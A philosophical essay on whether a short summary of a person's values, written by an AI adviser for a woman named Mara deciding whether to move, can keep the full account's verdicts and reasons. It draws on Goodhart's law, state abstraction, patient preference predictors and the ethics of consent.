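Yudkowsky argues against giving an AI ten moral principles. He writes what people care about as a sum of 245 components, *U*₁(*x*) + *U*₂(*x*) + … + *U*₂₄₅(*x*). Ten principles transfer only rough copies of the first ten components. Some error comes from the mismatch between each copy and its original, and the rest from losing *U*₁₁ to *U*₂₄₅ altogether. He adds that human psychology does not really run on utility functions, so the formula is only an illustration.

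The size of the loss depends on the weights, as a simple calculation shows. It is also only an illustration. Give every option 245 independent features, each drawn from a normal distribution with the same spread, and let the full account score an option by the weighted sum of its features. The summary keeps the ten largest weights and drops the others. The correlation between the two scores, *r*, is the square root of the ten squared weights divided by the sum of all 245 squared weights. For two options picked at random, the summary and the full account prefer the same one with probability

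1 − arccos(*r*)/π.

The formula can be explained geometrically. Each set of weights is an arrow in 245-dimensional space, and *r* is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. The difference between two random options points in a random direction. The scores disagree only when that direction is less than 90 degrees from one arrow and more than 90 degrees from the other, which is more likely the wider the angle between the arrows. A summary unrelated to the account (*r* = 0) agrees with it half the time.

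| How the weights fall | *r* | Agreement on random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| All 245 are equal | 0.20 | 56% |
| The *i*th weight is 1/√*i* | 0.69 | 74% |
| The *i*th weight is 1/*i* | 0.97 | 92% |

If all the considerations matter equally, Mara's ten do hardly better than a coin flip, and she would need 222 to reach 90 per cent agreement. She would need only six if the weights fall as 1/*i*.

The weights also affect how serious the mistakes are. With weights that fall as 1/*i*, nearly all the changed verdicts are close calls, where choosing the wrong option does little harm. With equal weights, the summary gets even clear decisions wrong. When one option leads by two standard deviations on the full account, a margin that fewer than one in twenty random pairs reach, the summary still ranks the other option higher about a third of the time.

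The reader needs to know how much weight each of the ten considerations carries, as well as which ten they are. If the adviser only lists the top ten and Mara treats them as equally important, agreement in the last row of the table drops from 92 to 76 per cent. This kind of mismatch, which Yudkowsky set aside as minor, lowers agreement here more than leaving out the other 235 considerations does.

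### Whether a person's values are concentrated

Nobody has a full account of anyone's good, so nobody can check how much weight each part of it carries. The closest evidence comes from attempts to summarise people's past judgments. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) used one language model, the *encoder*, to turn some of a person's ratings into a short description of the values that seemed to lie behind them. A second model, the *decoder*, used this description to predict how the same person had rated other items.

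To measure what share of the information the description preserved, the researchers recorded how much it reduced the decoder's prediction error compared with knowing nothing about the person. They then recorded the reduction when a decoder had the original ratings. The share preserved is the first reduction divided by the second. For example, if the error is 1.00 with no information, 0.85 with the description and 0.80 with the ratings, the description has preserved 0.15/0.20, or 75 per cent.

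The six datasets covered American and British opinion surveys, hate speech, offensive chatbot conversations, moral judgments and preferences between chatbot answers. On the four large datasets, the best encoder's descriptions preserved more than 70 per cent of the information. The other two were too small for firm comparisons. The decoder also seems to have used the descriptions sensibly, because another model correctly matched two descriptions to two sets of predictions 80 to 96 per cent of the time.

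But 100 per cent here means everything the decoder could get out of a set of past ratings, which is much less than the person's good. The American survey had 77 questions, so the text the encoder shortened was at most a few pages long. If someone answered in a hurry or from false information, a faithful description keeps the mistakes. In the moral-judgment data, the researchers treated each value, right or duty, rather than each person, as a separate rater. Preserving 70 per cent of the information also doesn't mean reaching the right verdict 70 per cent of the time. Sorensen and colleagues point out that different values can explain the same ratings, and they expect worse results for values that ordinary language does not represent well. An account that separates kinds of tiredness nobody has named would have this problem.

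Ratings on some topics could be shortened more than ratings on others. For offensive conversations and American opinions, the researchers replaced the individual descriptions with two ready-made ones and assigned each person the better fit. This kept 60 per cent of the information for the conversations and 51 per cent for the opinions. Eight ready-made descriptions did about as well as one written for each person. Grouping people worked less well for hate speech and moral judgments.

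These results concern how people differ from one another. Two hundred considerations could matter equally to everyone, and a description of one person would not need to mention any of them, because the decoder already has a rough model of what people are like. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), an AI with no information about a participant still predicted 65 per cent of the participant's choices, which suggests how much such background knowledge can contribute. Yudkowsky makes a similar point when he says that ten commandments make sense only to someone who is already human. A summary can be short if its reader already knows what it leaves out. Mara knows a great deal about being human and about herself, but she does not know the adviser's finer distinctions.

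*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) looked for the few features that drive each person's choices. A language model represented each film or moral dilemma as a list of 4,096 numbers. The researchers had another model suggest reasons for choosing one option over another, then condensed those reasons into ten named dimensions, such as emotional depth for films and privacy for dilemmas. They then located each dimension within the 4,096 numbers. Each of the two studies had about 450 participants, who made 20 choices each.

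The ten dimensions captured only about 15 per cent of the variation among the options. Yet they predicted people's choices at least about as well as the ten dimensions that capture the most variation, and 7 to 8 percentage points better than ten random ones. Most differences between films apparently matter little to the person choosing. This is encouraging for short summaries, but Wojtowicz and colleagues compared sets of ten dimensions with other sets of ten, so the results do not show how much a complete description of someone's taste would add. Choosing a film also involves less than choosing a career. And people's liking for a profile was a poor guide to its accuracy. On films, one group preferred profiles that included their own corrections, even though these predicted their choices no better.

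### Values that follow from other values

A person's values may also be easier to compress than they seem, because some of them follow from others. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) argues that values only look irreducibly complex. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin does not want a scorpion in his bedroom tonight. He infers this from things the cousin almost certainly cares about, such as his health, rather than from watching how he behaves around scorpions.

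In De Font-Reaulx's formula for such inferences, an outcome's value to someone is its value in itself plus the difference she expects it to make to the other things she values. In his example, Miriam wants a flu vaccination only because she does not want flu. If flu is worth −100 to her and she believes the vaccination cuts her chance of catching it from 10 to 4 per cent, the vaccination is worth 6. Anyone who knows how bad she considers flu and what she believes about the vaccine can work this out, so a list of her values could omit the vaccination.

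Much of Mara's account may have this structure. The rent, the pay and the price of train tickets might matter only because they affect how much money she has left at the end of the month. If all 245 considerations followed from a dozen basic ones, the adviser could state the dozen and leave Mara to work out the rest, which would be very different from discarding 235 independent components.

However, working them out takes facts as well as values. The adviser may know how ten more years of translating would affect Mara's sleep, but she does not, so she cannot draw the conclusion from a summary that omits this fact. The scorpion is also an easy case because nearly everybody wants to avoid being stung. Mara can learn from this kind of inference that better sleep counts for the move, but not how much sleep is worth to her compared with friendship, if she values both for their own sake. De Font-Reaulx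 is also describing what people value now, given their beliefs, and leaves open what a machine should do for someone who values smoking only because they think it is harmless. An adviser writing about that smoker's good would have to correct the belief first, and some of the smoker's other values might change with it.

### When the caveats go missing

A summary can also keep a consideration but drop the conditions it depends on. "You would sleep better in the town" might be true only if Mara avoids the school with the early start. An adviser that ranked statements by importance might leave this condition out because it has no weight of its own, even though the better sleep depends on it. The calculation cannot represent this kind of loss because it treats features as independent.

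Company reports are full of such caveats. In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had language models shorten 300 sections of quarterly reports and 297 transcripts of calls with investors. The summaries were about 4 per cent as long as the originals, which is also the proportion of Mara's considerations that fit on her page. Two other models read either the original or the summary and rated the company's prospects as good, neutral or poor.

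Ordinary summaries by one of the models changed the verdict for 31.5 per cent of the reports and 24.9 per cent of the calls. A model may judge the same text differently on a second reading, so the researchers also had the judges reread the originals. This changed only 7.0 and 5.7 per cent of the verdicts. The summaries generally read well and seemed factually plausible.

The loss of caveats explains part of the change in verdicts. Qualifications, comparisons and offsetting facts made up 25 per cent of the facts in the original reports but only 9 per cent of those in the summaries. When Lee and colleagues restored the missing caveats to summaries that had changed the verdict, the original verdict returned in 37 per cent of cases, compared with 16 to 19 per cent when they added the same number of other facts. Asking the summarising model to keep the qualifications without writing more reduced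 the changed verdicts on reports to 21.2 per cent. The instruction helped much less with the calls, whose summaries had already kept most of the caveats.

Even when summaries ran to 40 bullet points, verdicts changed more often than they did on rereading. Summaries of the same document by two different models also led to different verdicts about a quarter of the time. If this carries over to Mara, two honest advisers could start from the same full account and send her to different towns. It may not carry over, because the judges were language models, the documents were about money, and human readers might supply some of the missing caveats themselves.

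### Choosing options by their summary

All these figures are for options that don't depend on what the summary leaves out. The danger is greater when someone uses the summary to search for the best option, though this does no harm in the simple calculation with independent features. If Mara chose from 100 random lives the one that scored best on her ten equally weighted considerations, she would still get a life about half a standard deviation better than average, compared with 2.5 if she could use the full account.

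Real options involve trade-offs, however, because an hour or a euro spent on one thing is not available for another. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) proves a theorem about such trade-offs when a score rises with every attribute it includes but omits others. If the search for a higher score converges, every omitted attribute ends up as low as it can go. The loss can be severe if that minimum is low enough.

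Suppose the adviser has 245 units of Mara's time to divide among 245 equally important considerations, and each contributes the square root of the units it receives. An even division gives the best possible life, with a total of 245. Dividing the time at random gives about 217 on average. A life designed from the ten-item summary puts 24.5 units into each of the ten and none into the rest, for a total of about 49.5. If only those ten considerations are counted, as in the summary, the best life scores 10 and this one still scores about 49.5, almost five times as much.

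If the weights fall as 1/*i* instead, a life designed from the top ten reaches 97 per cent of the best possible total. But this assumes that Mara can do without the other 235 considerations entirely, which she can't if sleep is one of them. In the framework of *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026), if a score has a single highest attainable point, a strong enough search ends up near that point. Good results elsewhere then give no protection if that point is a disaster.

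Searching hard can also do harm through rare, very large errors in the measure. This is one form of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes three possibilities, which depend on how often extreme values occur in the true goal and in the measure's error. If extreme values are more common in the goal, choosing options with higher scores keeps helping. As extreme errors become more common, the highest scores first stop indicating anything about the goal and may then indicate worse outcomes. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) finds that when extreme values are rare in both, dropping the usual assumption that the goal and the error are independent doesn't change the kind of effect.

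Using the page to compare two existing jobs is therefore safer for Mara than having the adviser use it to design a life for her. The adviser can avoid the problem by designing with the full account and writing the summary afterwards. But if Mara keeps rejecting its proposals and asking for one that looks better on the page, she will be optimising for the page herself.

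## Whether a summary must preserve verdicts or reasons

The share of choices on which a summary and the full account disagree measures how often the summary gets a verdict wrong, but not whether it reaches its correct verdicts for the account's reasons.

Suppose the full account recommends that Mara move to the town because teaching would suit her, and her sister also lives there. One summary reads, "Move, because teaching would suit you." Another reads, "Move, because your sister is there." Both lead to the same choice until her sister takes a job abroad. Someone relying on the second summary would then tell Mara to stay, even though the full account's reason for moving still holds. The single word "Move" would have served her better than the second summary, since it would still be correct, though only by luck.

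### The two standards

A summary is verdict-preserving relative to a set of cases, *C*, if its verdicts match the full account's in every case in *C*. Each case consists of a situation and the options Mara has in it. Both summaries are verdict-preserving if *C* contains only today's case, but only the work summary is if *C* also contains the case in which her sister has left.

To also be reason-preserving, a summary must convey which considerations matter in those cases, whether each counts for or against an option, and what would change the verdict. It can do this in fewer than 245 entries, since "you would be 100 euros a month worse off" can stand for every consideration that matters only through its effect on her finances. But it must mention her sister's job prospects if *C* includes a case in which they would reverse the verdict.

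### What more cases reveal

Her sister's departure distinguishes the two summaries because it changes only one of the two considerations. Under the full account, either consideration might also be enough to justify the move, or both might be needed.

| Case | Only the sister counts | Only the work counts | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sister there, work suits her | move | move | move | move |
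| Sister there, work doesn't suit her | move | stay | move | stay |
| Sister gone, work suits her | stay | move | move | stay |
| Sister gone, work doesn't suit her | stay | stay | stay | stay |

The top row is today's case, where all four possibilities give the same verdict. If Mara learns that the account would still recommend the move without her sister, she can rule out two of them. She can then decide between the other two by learning the verdict on a town where her sister lives but the work would not suit her. She would then have learned something about the account's reasons from its verdicts alone.

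This gets harder as the considerations multiply. If each of the 245 either holds or doesn't, there are far too many cases for Mara to check. She would need far fewer if she knew that the account added up weights, but even then the verdicts might not reveal the weights. Suppose one account gives her sister 3 points, the teaching job 2 and her friends in the city 4, and recommends the move when the town has the higher total. Another account gives them 3, 3 and 5. They agree in all eight combinations of sister, job and friends, although the first counts her sister for more than the job and the second counts them equally. They differ only in a new kind of case, such as a choice between a town with her sister and another town with the teaching job.

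Different reasons may support the same choices in every life open to Mara. Suppose that she always enjoys herself more the more she sees her sister. On one account the time together is good in itself, and on another only the enjoyment is good, but both always lead to the same recommendation. To tell them apart, Mara would have to imagine a visit in which she feels nothing, and such a visit will never happen.

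### Theories that agree about every act

Moral philosophers face the same difficulty. Parfit argued that his preferred versions of three rival moral theories recommend essentially the same acts, as if their supporters were climbing one mountain from different sides. In *What Matters and How it Matters*, Dietrich and List (2017) describe precisely how theories can agree in this way and still differ.

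They divide a moral theory into two parts. One part specifies which properties of the options matter in each situation, and the other ranks sets of those properties. Let *N*(*x*, *K*) be the set of relevant properties that option *x* has in situation *K*. The option is permissible if

*N*(*x*, *K*) ⊵ *N*(*y*, *K*) for every available option *y*,

where ⊵ means "ranks at least as high as". For Mara, moving might have the set {sister nearby, suitable work} and staying the set {friends nearby}, and the verdict depends on which ranks higher. Dietrich and List are concerned with what is permissible, not with what is good for one person, but an account that weighs considerations for Mara has the same two parts.

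A summary that only ranks the options can lose verdicts as well as reasons. In one of Amartya Sen's examples, a polite guest may take any slice of cake except the biggest. Offered a big, a medium and a small slice, she may take the medium or the small one. If the big slice is gone, the medium one is the biggest, so she may take only the small one. No fixed ranking of the slices gives both verdicts, because the medium and small slices would have to tie in the first case but not in the second. The reason "don't take the biggest" is short and gives both verdicts.

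But even a complete set of verdicts often fits more than one set of reasons. On one account, lower pay counts against the move while Mara's mother is well, but stops mattering when she is dying. On another, "losing pay while your mother is well" always counts against a move. The accounts differ on whether the same things always matter, but they agree on what Mara should do. Dietrich and List prove that if what matters in a theory changes with the situation, and the theory fits their framework, then another theory gives exactly the same verdicts while counting the same properties everywhere. Some of those properties may have to refer to the situation, as "losing pay while your mother is well" does.

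Philosophers disagree about how much this matters. Dietrich and List compare the question to a dispute about scientific theories that fit the same observations. People who see a theory as a tool for handling observations think the choice between such theories matters little, and the philosopher Jamie Dreier takes a similar view of moral theories that give the same verdicts. Dietrich and List think that anyone who cares about reasons should disagree with him. The example about pay seems to favour Dreier, since Mara would live the same way on either account and probably feel the same about it. The example about enjoyment favours Dietrich and List, because Mara may well object to an account on which her sister matters only as a source of enjoyment, even if following it would never lead her to a bad choice.

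If any property can count as a reason, an account could give empty reasons. It could rank options by properties such as "being option *x* in situation *K*", which would fit any verdicts and explain none of them. Dietrich and List suggest admitting only properties that meet some test, such as being natural, simple or salient to people. Salience is an awkward test for a superhuman account, which might rely on differences nobody has noticed, such as one between two kinds of tiredness. A better test may be whether the property helps with new cases. A real difference between kinds of tiredness might help with thousands of them, while "being option *x* in situation *K*" applies to only one case.

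An ordinary property can fit the verdicts too without being a reason. Schwarz, in *Dietrich and List on reasons*, imagines someone who prefers coffee to peppermint tea for its taste, in a place that serves coffee in red cups and tea in blue ones. Cup colour correctly predicts the preference, but the person does not care about it. Schwarz also distinguishes what ultimately matters to someone from facts that merely bear on it, as rain does for someone who wants to stay dry. Mara's sister might matter to her for the sister's own sake, or because Mara would be lonely there without her. If the sister left and an old friend moved there, the friend could cure the loneliness but not replace the sister. Mara cannot tell from the words "because your sister is there" which of these the account means.

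### From the whole model to the best action

Verdicts and reasons are not the only things a summary might keep. Researchers who study planning by machines describe a task as a set of situations, the actions possible in each, the chances of what follows and a reward for each step. They call such a task a Markov decision process, or MDP. To make it smaller, they group situations together and treat each group as one, which they call abstraction. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, brought the existing ways of doing this into a single scheme, and *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* reviews five of them. From finest to coarsest, they group situations that have the same:

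- rewards and chances of what follows, for every action
- value for every action, whatever policy the agent follows afterwards
- value for every action, if the agent chooses as well as possible afterwards
- best action, with the same value
- best action, whatever its value.

Each level keeps everything that the levels below it keep. The bottom level keeps only verdicts, and it can mislead anyone who uses it to plan. Suppose Mara could teach at either of two schools. A life at the school with the late start is worth 10 to her, and a life at the school with the early start is worth 2. Her best action at either school is to stay there, so the bottom level puts both schools in one group. If she values each school at the group's average of 6, and the early-start school offers a bonus worth 1, she compares 6 with 7 and chooses the early-start school. She ends up with 3 instead of 10, even though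 the advice to stay was right at both schools. The level above avoids this mistake because it groups situations only if their best actions are equally valuable.

The middle level shows how far ahead the best option is. If moving is worth 70 and staying 62, Mara knows that a new consideration worth 10 in favour of staying would reverse the verdict, provided the adviser had not already counted it. But even the finest level, which gives the reward for each step as a number, stops short of giving reasons. Mara could know every number without knowing why a late start is worth so much to her.

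### Deciding for patients who cannot decide

People in medicine have argued for years about whether a correct verdict is enough. When a patient can no longer make her own decisions, a relative or other surrogate usually tries to decide as she would have. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) separates this standard into a factual question about what she would have decided and a moral claim that others should decide the same way.

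*Treatment Decision Making for Incapacitated Patients* (Rid and Wendler, 2014) examines whether a *patient preference predictor* could feasibly help with the factual question. Researchers would ask a large sample of people which treatments they would want in various situations, then use the answers to predict what a patient of a given age, gender and insurance status would want. The predictor is meant to improve on relatives' guesses, which were only slightly better than chance in studies of cases with no clear medical answer, according to *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024).

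Their example is S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state after a cardiac arrest. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. A predictor might find that most young women like her would not want it. But as Earp and colleagues report, the philosopher Stephen John objected in 2014 that a correct guess is not enough to respect a patient's autonomy. On the strong form of his view, others should decide for S using only the reasons, values and evidence that she took into account or would have. These probably don't include the preferences of other women her age.

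Sharadin (2019), in *Should Aggregate Patient Preference Data Be Used to Make Decisions*, asks which facts a predictor should use and how to weigh them. He adds that several models might solve both problems reasonably. If those models disagreed about S, her doctors would still need a way to choose between them.

Earp and colleagues propose a personalised predictor, a language model trained further on material such as S's emails, medical records and answers to questionnaires. It might predict that S, unlike most women of her age, would have wanted the feeding to continue. They think this comes closer to respecting her, because the prediction would draw on her own values. They answer the complaint that a machine cannot appreciate her reasons by arguing that nobody demands as much of relatives. If S had recently told her husband what she wanted but not why, few people would think that acting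 on his report failed to respect her. Many patients could not explain their preferences even if asked.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that respecting S requires understanding her. But her husband would be passing on a decision that S had made. A predictor, however much personal data it uses, infers what a patient probably wanted. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) stresses that this is not the same as a preference she has formed, thought about and authorised others to use.

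Critics of the personalised version have repeatedly focused on reasons. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) reply that knowing what a patient wants is useful even if no one knows why. Their example is a grandfather who has a firm preference about treatment if he is ever in a coma with less than a 25 per cent chance of full recovery. That is true, but his family may still need the reason in a case he did not foresee. Suppose he wanted no treatment below 25 per cent, and he now has a 20 per cent chance of recovering fully and a further 60 per cent chance of recovering enough to recognise his grandchildren. He would probably still refuse treatment if he dreaded depending on others, but he might accept it if he dreaded never knowing his family again.

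Earp and colleagues also think that a predictor could give reasons for people to check. It might point to an old email in which the patient wrote that he would never want to be kept alive unable to communicate, as a friend's father was after a stroke. The family could weigh this against what else they knew about him. But a language model can produce a sensible reason that played no part in its prediction. One way to test whether the email played a part would be to remove it and see whether the prediction changed.

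The method can also matter because the patient cares about it. S might have objected to anyone searching her social media posts to work out what she wanted, even if the result was accurate. A complete account of what she cared about would include any such objection, so a predictor that left it out would have got one of her preferences wrong.

The debate supports preserving verdicts more strongly for S than for Mara. Nobody can show S the reasons and ask whether they are hers, so the reasons can only help other people decide. Mara can still say that the account is wrong about her. Earp and colleagues mention a proposal that would give patients the same chance by having a predictor draft their instructions while they are well, for them to approve or edit.

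### Measuring lost verdicts

The accuracy a predictor needs is also disputed. An early prototype of a personalised predictor was 70.6 per cent accurate. Kim (2014) argues in *Improving Medical Decisions for Incapacitated Persons* that researchers cannot validate any such predictor beyond the reliability of people's preferences about future treatment, which is 60 to 80 per cent. If a patient gives one answer in March and another in June, a predictor cannot match both.

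Lee and colleagues had the same problem with their summaries of company reports, so they also measured how often verdicts changed on rereading. They had each judge read a text three times and averaged the probabilities it gave to good, neutral and poor prospects. The *flip rate* is the share of documents for which the most probable verdict changes after summarising. The *total variation distance* is half the sum of the absolute changes in the three probabilities. Suppose a judge gives good, neutral and poor prospects probabilities of 30, 60 and 10 per cent after reading the original, and 40, 45 and 15 per cent after reading the summary. The verdict is neutral both times, but the distance is (10 + 15 + 5)/2, or 15 percentage points.

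This second measure detects damage that hasn't changed a verdict but might when another fact comes in. For the reports, it averaged 15.3 points after ordinary summaries and 5.0 after rereading. The flip rate also depends on the number of possible verdicts. For calls with investors, it rose from 23.9 to 30.7 per cent when one judge chose among five forecasts instead of three. An adviser would probably find fewer errors by testing Mara's summary on "stay or move" than on a choice of five towns.

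Lee and colleagues also tried a program that compared several summaries, checked the original where they disagreed and picked the summary it best supported. This reduced the flip rate for reports to 19.5 per cent, which is much lower than the rate for ordinary summaries. It is only slightly lower than the rate when asking for the caveats, and that difference could be due to chance.

On today's case, the sister summary and the work summary would both have a flip rate of zero. A tester could tell them apart only by changing one fact at a time and checking whether each summary's verdict changed whenever the full account's did. This would use verdicts to test for reasons, and it would have the limits described above.

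### Which standard suits which use

If Mara must answer a landlord by Friday and nothing relevant will change before then, a correct verdict is enough, as long as she has good reason to rely on it. If she fell ill and her sister had to decide for her, her sister would need verdicts on the situations likely to arise, and preferably reasons she could apply to any that nobody had foreseen. To compare schools or respond to a new offer, Mara needs at least the values of her options. To judge whether the account is right about her, she needs its reasons. She may know, for example, that she and her sister quarrel whenever they live close together, but she will not think to mention it if she reads only "Move".

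Reasons take up space, so the adviser might give Mara only the verdict and a list of the changes that would reverse it. Suppose the considerations add up, the case for moving is ahead by 30 points, and only six of the considerations in favour of moving are worth more than 30 each. Those six would fit on a page, and Mara would know that losing any other single one would not change the verdict. But she would not know whether losing two of the others at once would change it, or why the six matter. "Your sister leaves" could be on the list whether her sister mattered for her own sake or as a cure for loneliness, so the adviser would have to add a sentence saying which.

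## Whether approving a summary commits one to the full account

Suppose Mara's page gives the verdict and ten considerations with their weights. She thinks about the page for a week and endorses it. The full account contains another 235 considerations that she has never seen. Even if every line on the page is accurate, it is not obvious that the adviser may record her as having endorsed the full account.

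### What follows from what

If the page is accurate, anyone who accepts all 245 considerations in the full account has accepted the ten on the page, but accepting the ten does not commit her to the full account. Even if each of the other 235 could only count for or against moving, there would be more than 10<sup>70</sup> possible accounts with the same ten considerations on their summaries. Adding the verdict to the page rules out the accounts on which she should stay, but the rest may still differ on nearly everything the page leaves out.

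One bad line on the page is enough for Mara to reject the full account, even though approving ten good lines is not enough to approve it. If the page is accurate and the account ranks low rent above seeing her mother, and she is sure that this is wrong, she cannot endorse the account as it stands.

Approving of a full account also does not reliably mean approving of a summary it implies. "Move, and take the school with the late start" implies "move", but Mara could approve of the longer advice and reject the shorter, because the shorter leaves open the school with the early start.

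### Approving something as described

Approval works this way because it is what philosophers call a propositional attitude. Mara approves of something as a particular statement describes it. Quine called such attitudes *referentially opaque*, meaning that replacing one description of a thing with another can make a true report of someone's attitude false. Mara approves of moving to the town where her mother lives. If that town also has the worst air in the region, it does not follow that she approves of moving to the town with the worst air.

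Elizabeth Anscombe made a similar point about action. A man may know that he is sawing a plank but not that the plank belongs to Smith. He saws the plank intentionally but does not intentionally saw Smith's plank, even though both descriptions are of the same act.

O'Neill (2001), in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information*, applies the idea to medicine. A patient who consents to a diagnostic genetic test without understanding what a positive result would mean has not consented to receiving the bad news. Her consent does not automatically extend to the logical implications, consequences or more specific aspects of what she agreed to. O'Neill concludes that people give properly informed consent to rather little, a theme she and Neil Manson later developed in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007). Most of what Mara's page omits is more specific aspects of the move.

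The adviser might reply that Mara could have asked for the other 235 considerations and did not. But she may have said nothing because she was tired, and O'Neill thinks silence is poor evidence of consent, since people also keep quiet when they have not noticed something, cannot be bothered or fear what would happen if they objected.

### Consequences she has not noticed

Approving a summary seems to commit Mara to more than its exact words. Isaac Levi and Robert Brandom both treated belief as a kind of commitment, and held that people are bound by the consequences of what they accept, including the ones they have not noticed. If Mara accepts that she would be 100 euros a month worse off in the town, she is committed to being 1,200 euros a year worse off, even if she has not done the multiplication. If the yearly figure shocks her, she must either accept it or give up the monthly one.

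Mara can be committed to something without approving of it, since she might change her mind about the move when she sees the yearly figure. Commitment still explains how she can be answerable for more than she has thought about.

It helps with only a small part of the account, because most of the details missing from the page do not follow from it. The rent, the pay and her mother's age imply nothing about a friend in the city. The exceptions are derived values of the kind de Font-Reaulx described, such as the cost of train tickets, and even these follow only if the page includes the facts needed to work them out.

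### Consent and endorsement

The most careful work on what a "yes" covers is about consent, which differs from endorsement. Mara gives the adviser a new permission if she consents to its ending her lease, but if she endorses the account, she only judges that it describes her good correctly.

A person may be able to consent while understanding very little. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* argues that she needs to understand only that she is giving consent, how to exercise her right to give or refuse it, and what the other person is asking her to consent to. *The Scope of Consent* adds that what an act of consent permits is not the same as what the person intends. After reading one page, Mara could therefore authorise the adviser to arrange the whole move without endorsing its reasons for recommending it.

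Taylor goes further in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, arguing that neither ignorance nor false belief compromises a person's autonomy with respect to her decisions. Many writers on medical ethics would disagree. But even if he is right and Mara's decision to move is entirely her own, she has not judged considerations she has never seen.

Consent is still a useful model, because people who ask for it, like the adviser, have to describe something briefly to a person who might care about a detail they leave out. *The Permissive Intention Principle* gives a reason to take this problem seriously: there is little value in controlling whether one consents without also controlling what one consents to. The same seems true of Mara's approval.

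### The omission test

Dougherty (2013) gives a demanding answer in *Sex, Lies, and Consent*. He argues that deceiving someone into sex invalidates her consent if the deception hides a *deal-breaker*, a feature that would make her unwilling, all things considered, however trivial it might seem to anyone else.

In one of his examples, a man who loathes Chihuahuas lends Aisha a key to his flat because she tells him her dog is a Great Dane. He comes home to find a Chihuahua. Aisha says he agreed to let her dog in, but he agreed to let in a Great Dane, which her dog is not.

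Dougherty's explanation is that people waive only the rights they intend to waive, and that intentions have unstated limits. Someone buying a puppy does not intend to buy one with rabies, even if rabies never crosses her mind. So a person can consent to an event without being aware of all its features, but her consent covers it only if she would still be happy to go along with it whichever of those features she became aware of.

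For accounts of a person's good, this gives an *omission test*. Mara's approval of the page extends to the full account if nothing the page leaves out would have changed her approval. The test requires less of her than reading 245 considerations, and it picks out the details that matter to her. If the page omits the colour of the town's buses, her approval is probably unaffected. But suppose it also omits the most important consideration in the account, that moving would get her away from a friend she loves. If she would have withdrawn her approval on learning this, she has not endorsed the account, even though every line she read was true.

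Mara's approval of the page itself may be valid. In *Not What I Agreed To*, Tilton and Jenkins Ichikawa (2021) argue similarly that in sexual deception the consent is valid but is not consent to the act that happened. They rely partly on the conventions of language to distinguish secretly removing a condom, which results in nonconsensual sex, from telling a white lie, which does not. Conventions help less in Mara's case. Tenants generally know that signing a lease commits them to the pages they skipped, but no convention establishes what a person agrees to when she approves a summary of her own good.

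### One detail at a time or all of them together

Bromwich and Millum (2018), in *Lies, Control, and Consent*, report a difficulty that a referee raised for Dougherty's view. Riya might accept Owen if she knew neither what he watched on television nor that he always stands up to bullies, turn him down if she knew only the first, and accept him if she knew both. It is hard to see why her partly informed answer should be the one that counts.

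Mara could be in the same position. If she learns only that the account treats distance from her friend as a benefit, she withdraws her approval. If she also learns that she lies awake after most of her friend's phone calls, and that the friendship would probably last longer if they lived further apart, she approves again.

A strict version of the omission test requires that no missing detail would change her mind if she heard it alone. Hardly any summary would pass. If each of the 235 missing considerations had an independent 1 per cent chance of changing her mind, the chance that none would is only 9 per cent. For that chance to reach 90 per cent, each consideration's chance of changing her mind would have to fall to about one in 2,200.

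A more lenient version requires only that she would still approve after hearing everything together. But Mara cannot take in everything together, so the approval would have to come from her fully informed self, and she may doubt, as Rosati suggested, that such a person speaks for her. A sensible compromise is to consider each detail alongside the others that explain it, but somebody has to choose those others. An adviser that could always find a consoling fact might get Mara to accept almost anything.

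The test must also concern how Mara would have reacted when she approved the page, not how she feels later. Bromwich and Millum object that, on Dougherty's view, a person's later feelings could decide whether her earlier consent was valid. A woman deceived about whether a man was married might later find that she did not mind, and her consent would become valid in retrospect. Another might knowingly break her own rule against sleeping with a married man, and her regret the next day would make her consent invalid. Bromwich and Millum find these results incredible. Mara might likewise stop minding about her friend after a year in the town, but that would not show that she had endorsed the account before she left.

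Her reaction might also be finely balanced. According to Bromwich and Millum, Manson thinks that consent is still valid when someone is deceived about a weak deal-breaker, one that could easily not have mattered to her. They reply that it did matter, and that a deceived person would not be comforted to hear that she might easily not have cared. They seem right about consent, where the other person needs to know whether he may go ahead. Manson's idea is more useful for endorsement. If Mara would have withdrawn her approval on a bad day but kept it on a good one, recording either a firm yes or a firm no would be misleading.

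### What the adviser knew

In Dougherty's hardest case, Candace asks to store a pair of skis in Courtney's basement, and Courtney agrees. Neither knows that the skis once belonged to Stalin, and Courtney would have refused if she had known. Dougherty accepts that Courtney did not validly consent, but he thinks Candace's ignorance fully excuses her.

Bromwich and Millum think that Courtney did consent. In their view, deception invalidates consent because it lets one person control another's decision. If Yadira asks Dashawn for fifty dollars for child refugees and means to keep it, she controls his choice by hiding a fact that she knows would decide it. Candace knew no more than Courtney did, so she did not control Courtney's decision. They add that Dougherty's view would impose an absurd duty on couples who hardly know each other. Each would have good reason to think that some unknown fact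 would quite likely put the other off, so they would have to spend at least an hour going through possible deal-breakers or not have sex.

In *Informed Consent*, Millum and Bromwich (2021) distinguish what the person asking for consent must disclose from what the person consenting must understand. The standard view requires people to understand the information that others must disclose to them. Studies have found that participants in clinical research often understand the risks poorly, and Millum and Bromwich point out that, on the standard view, those participants did not give valid consent. Chwang proposes a practical criterion, that what someone must disclose depends on what the other person needs to know to make the decision.

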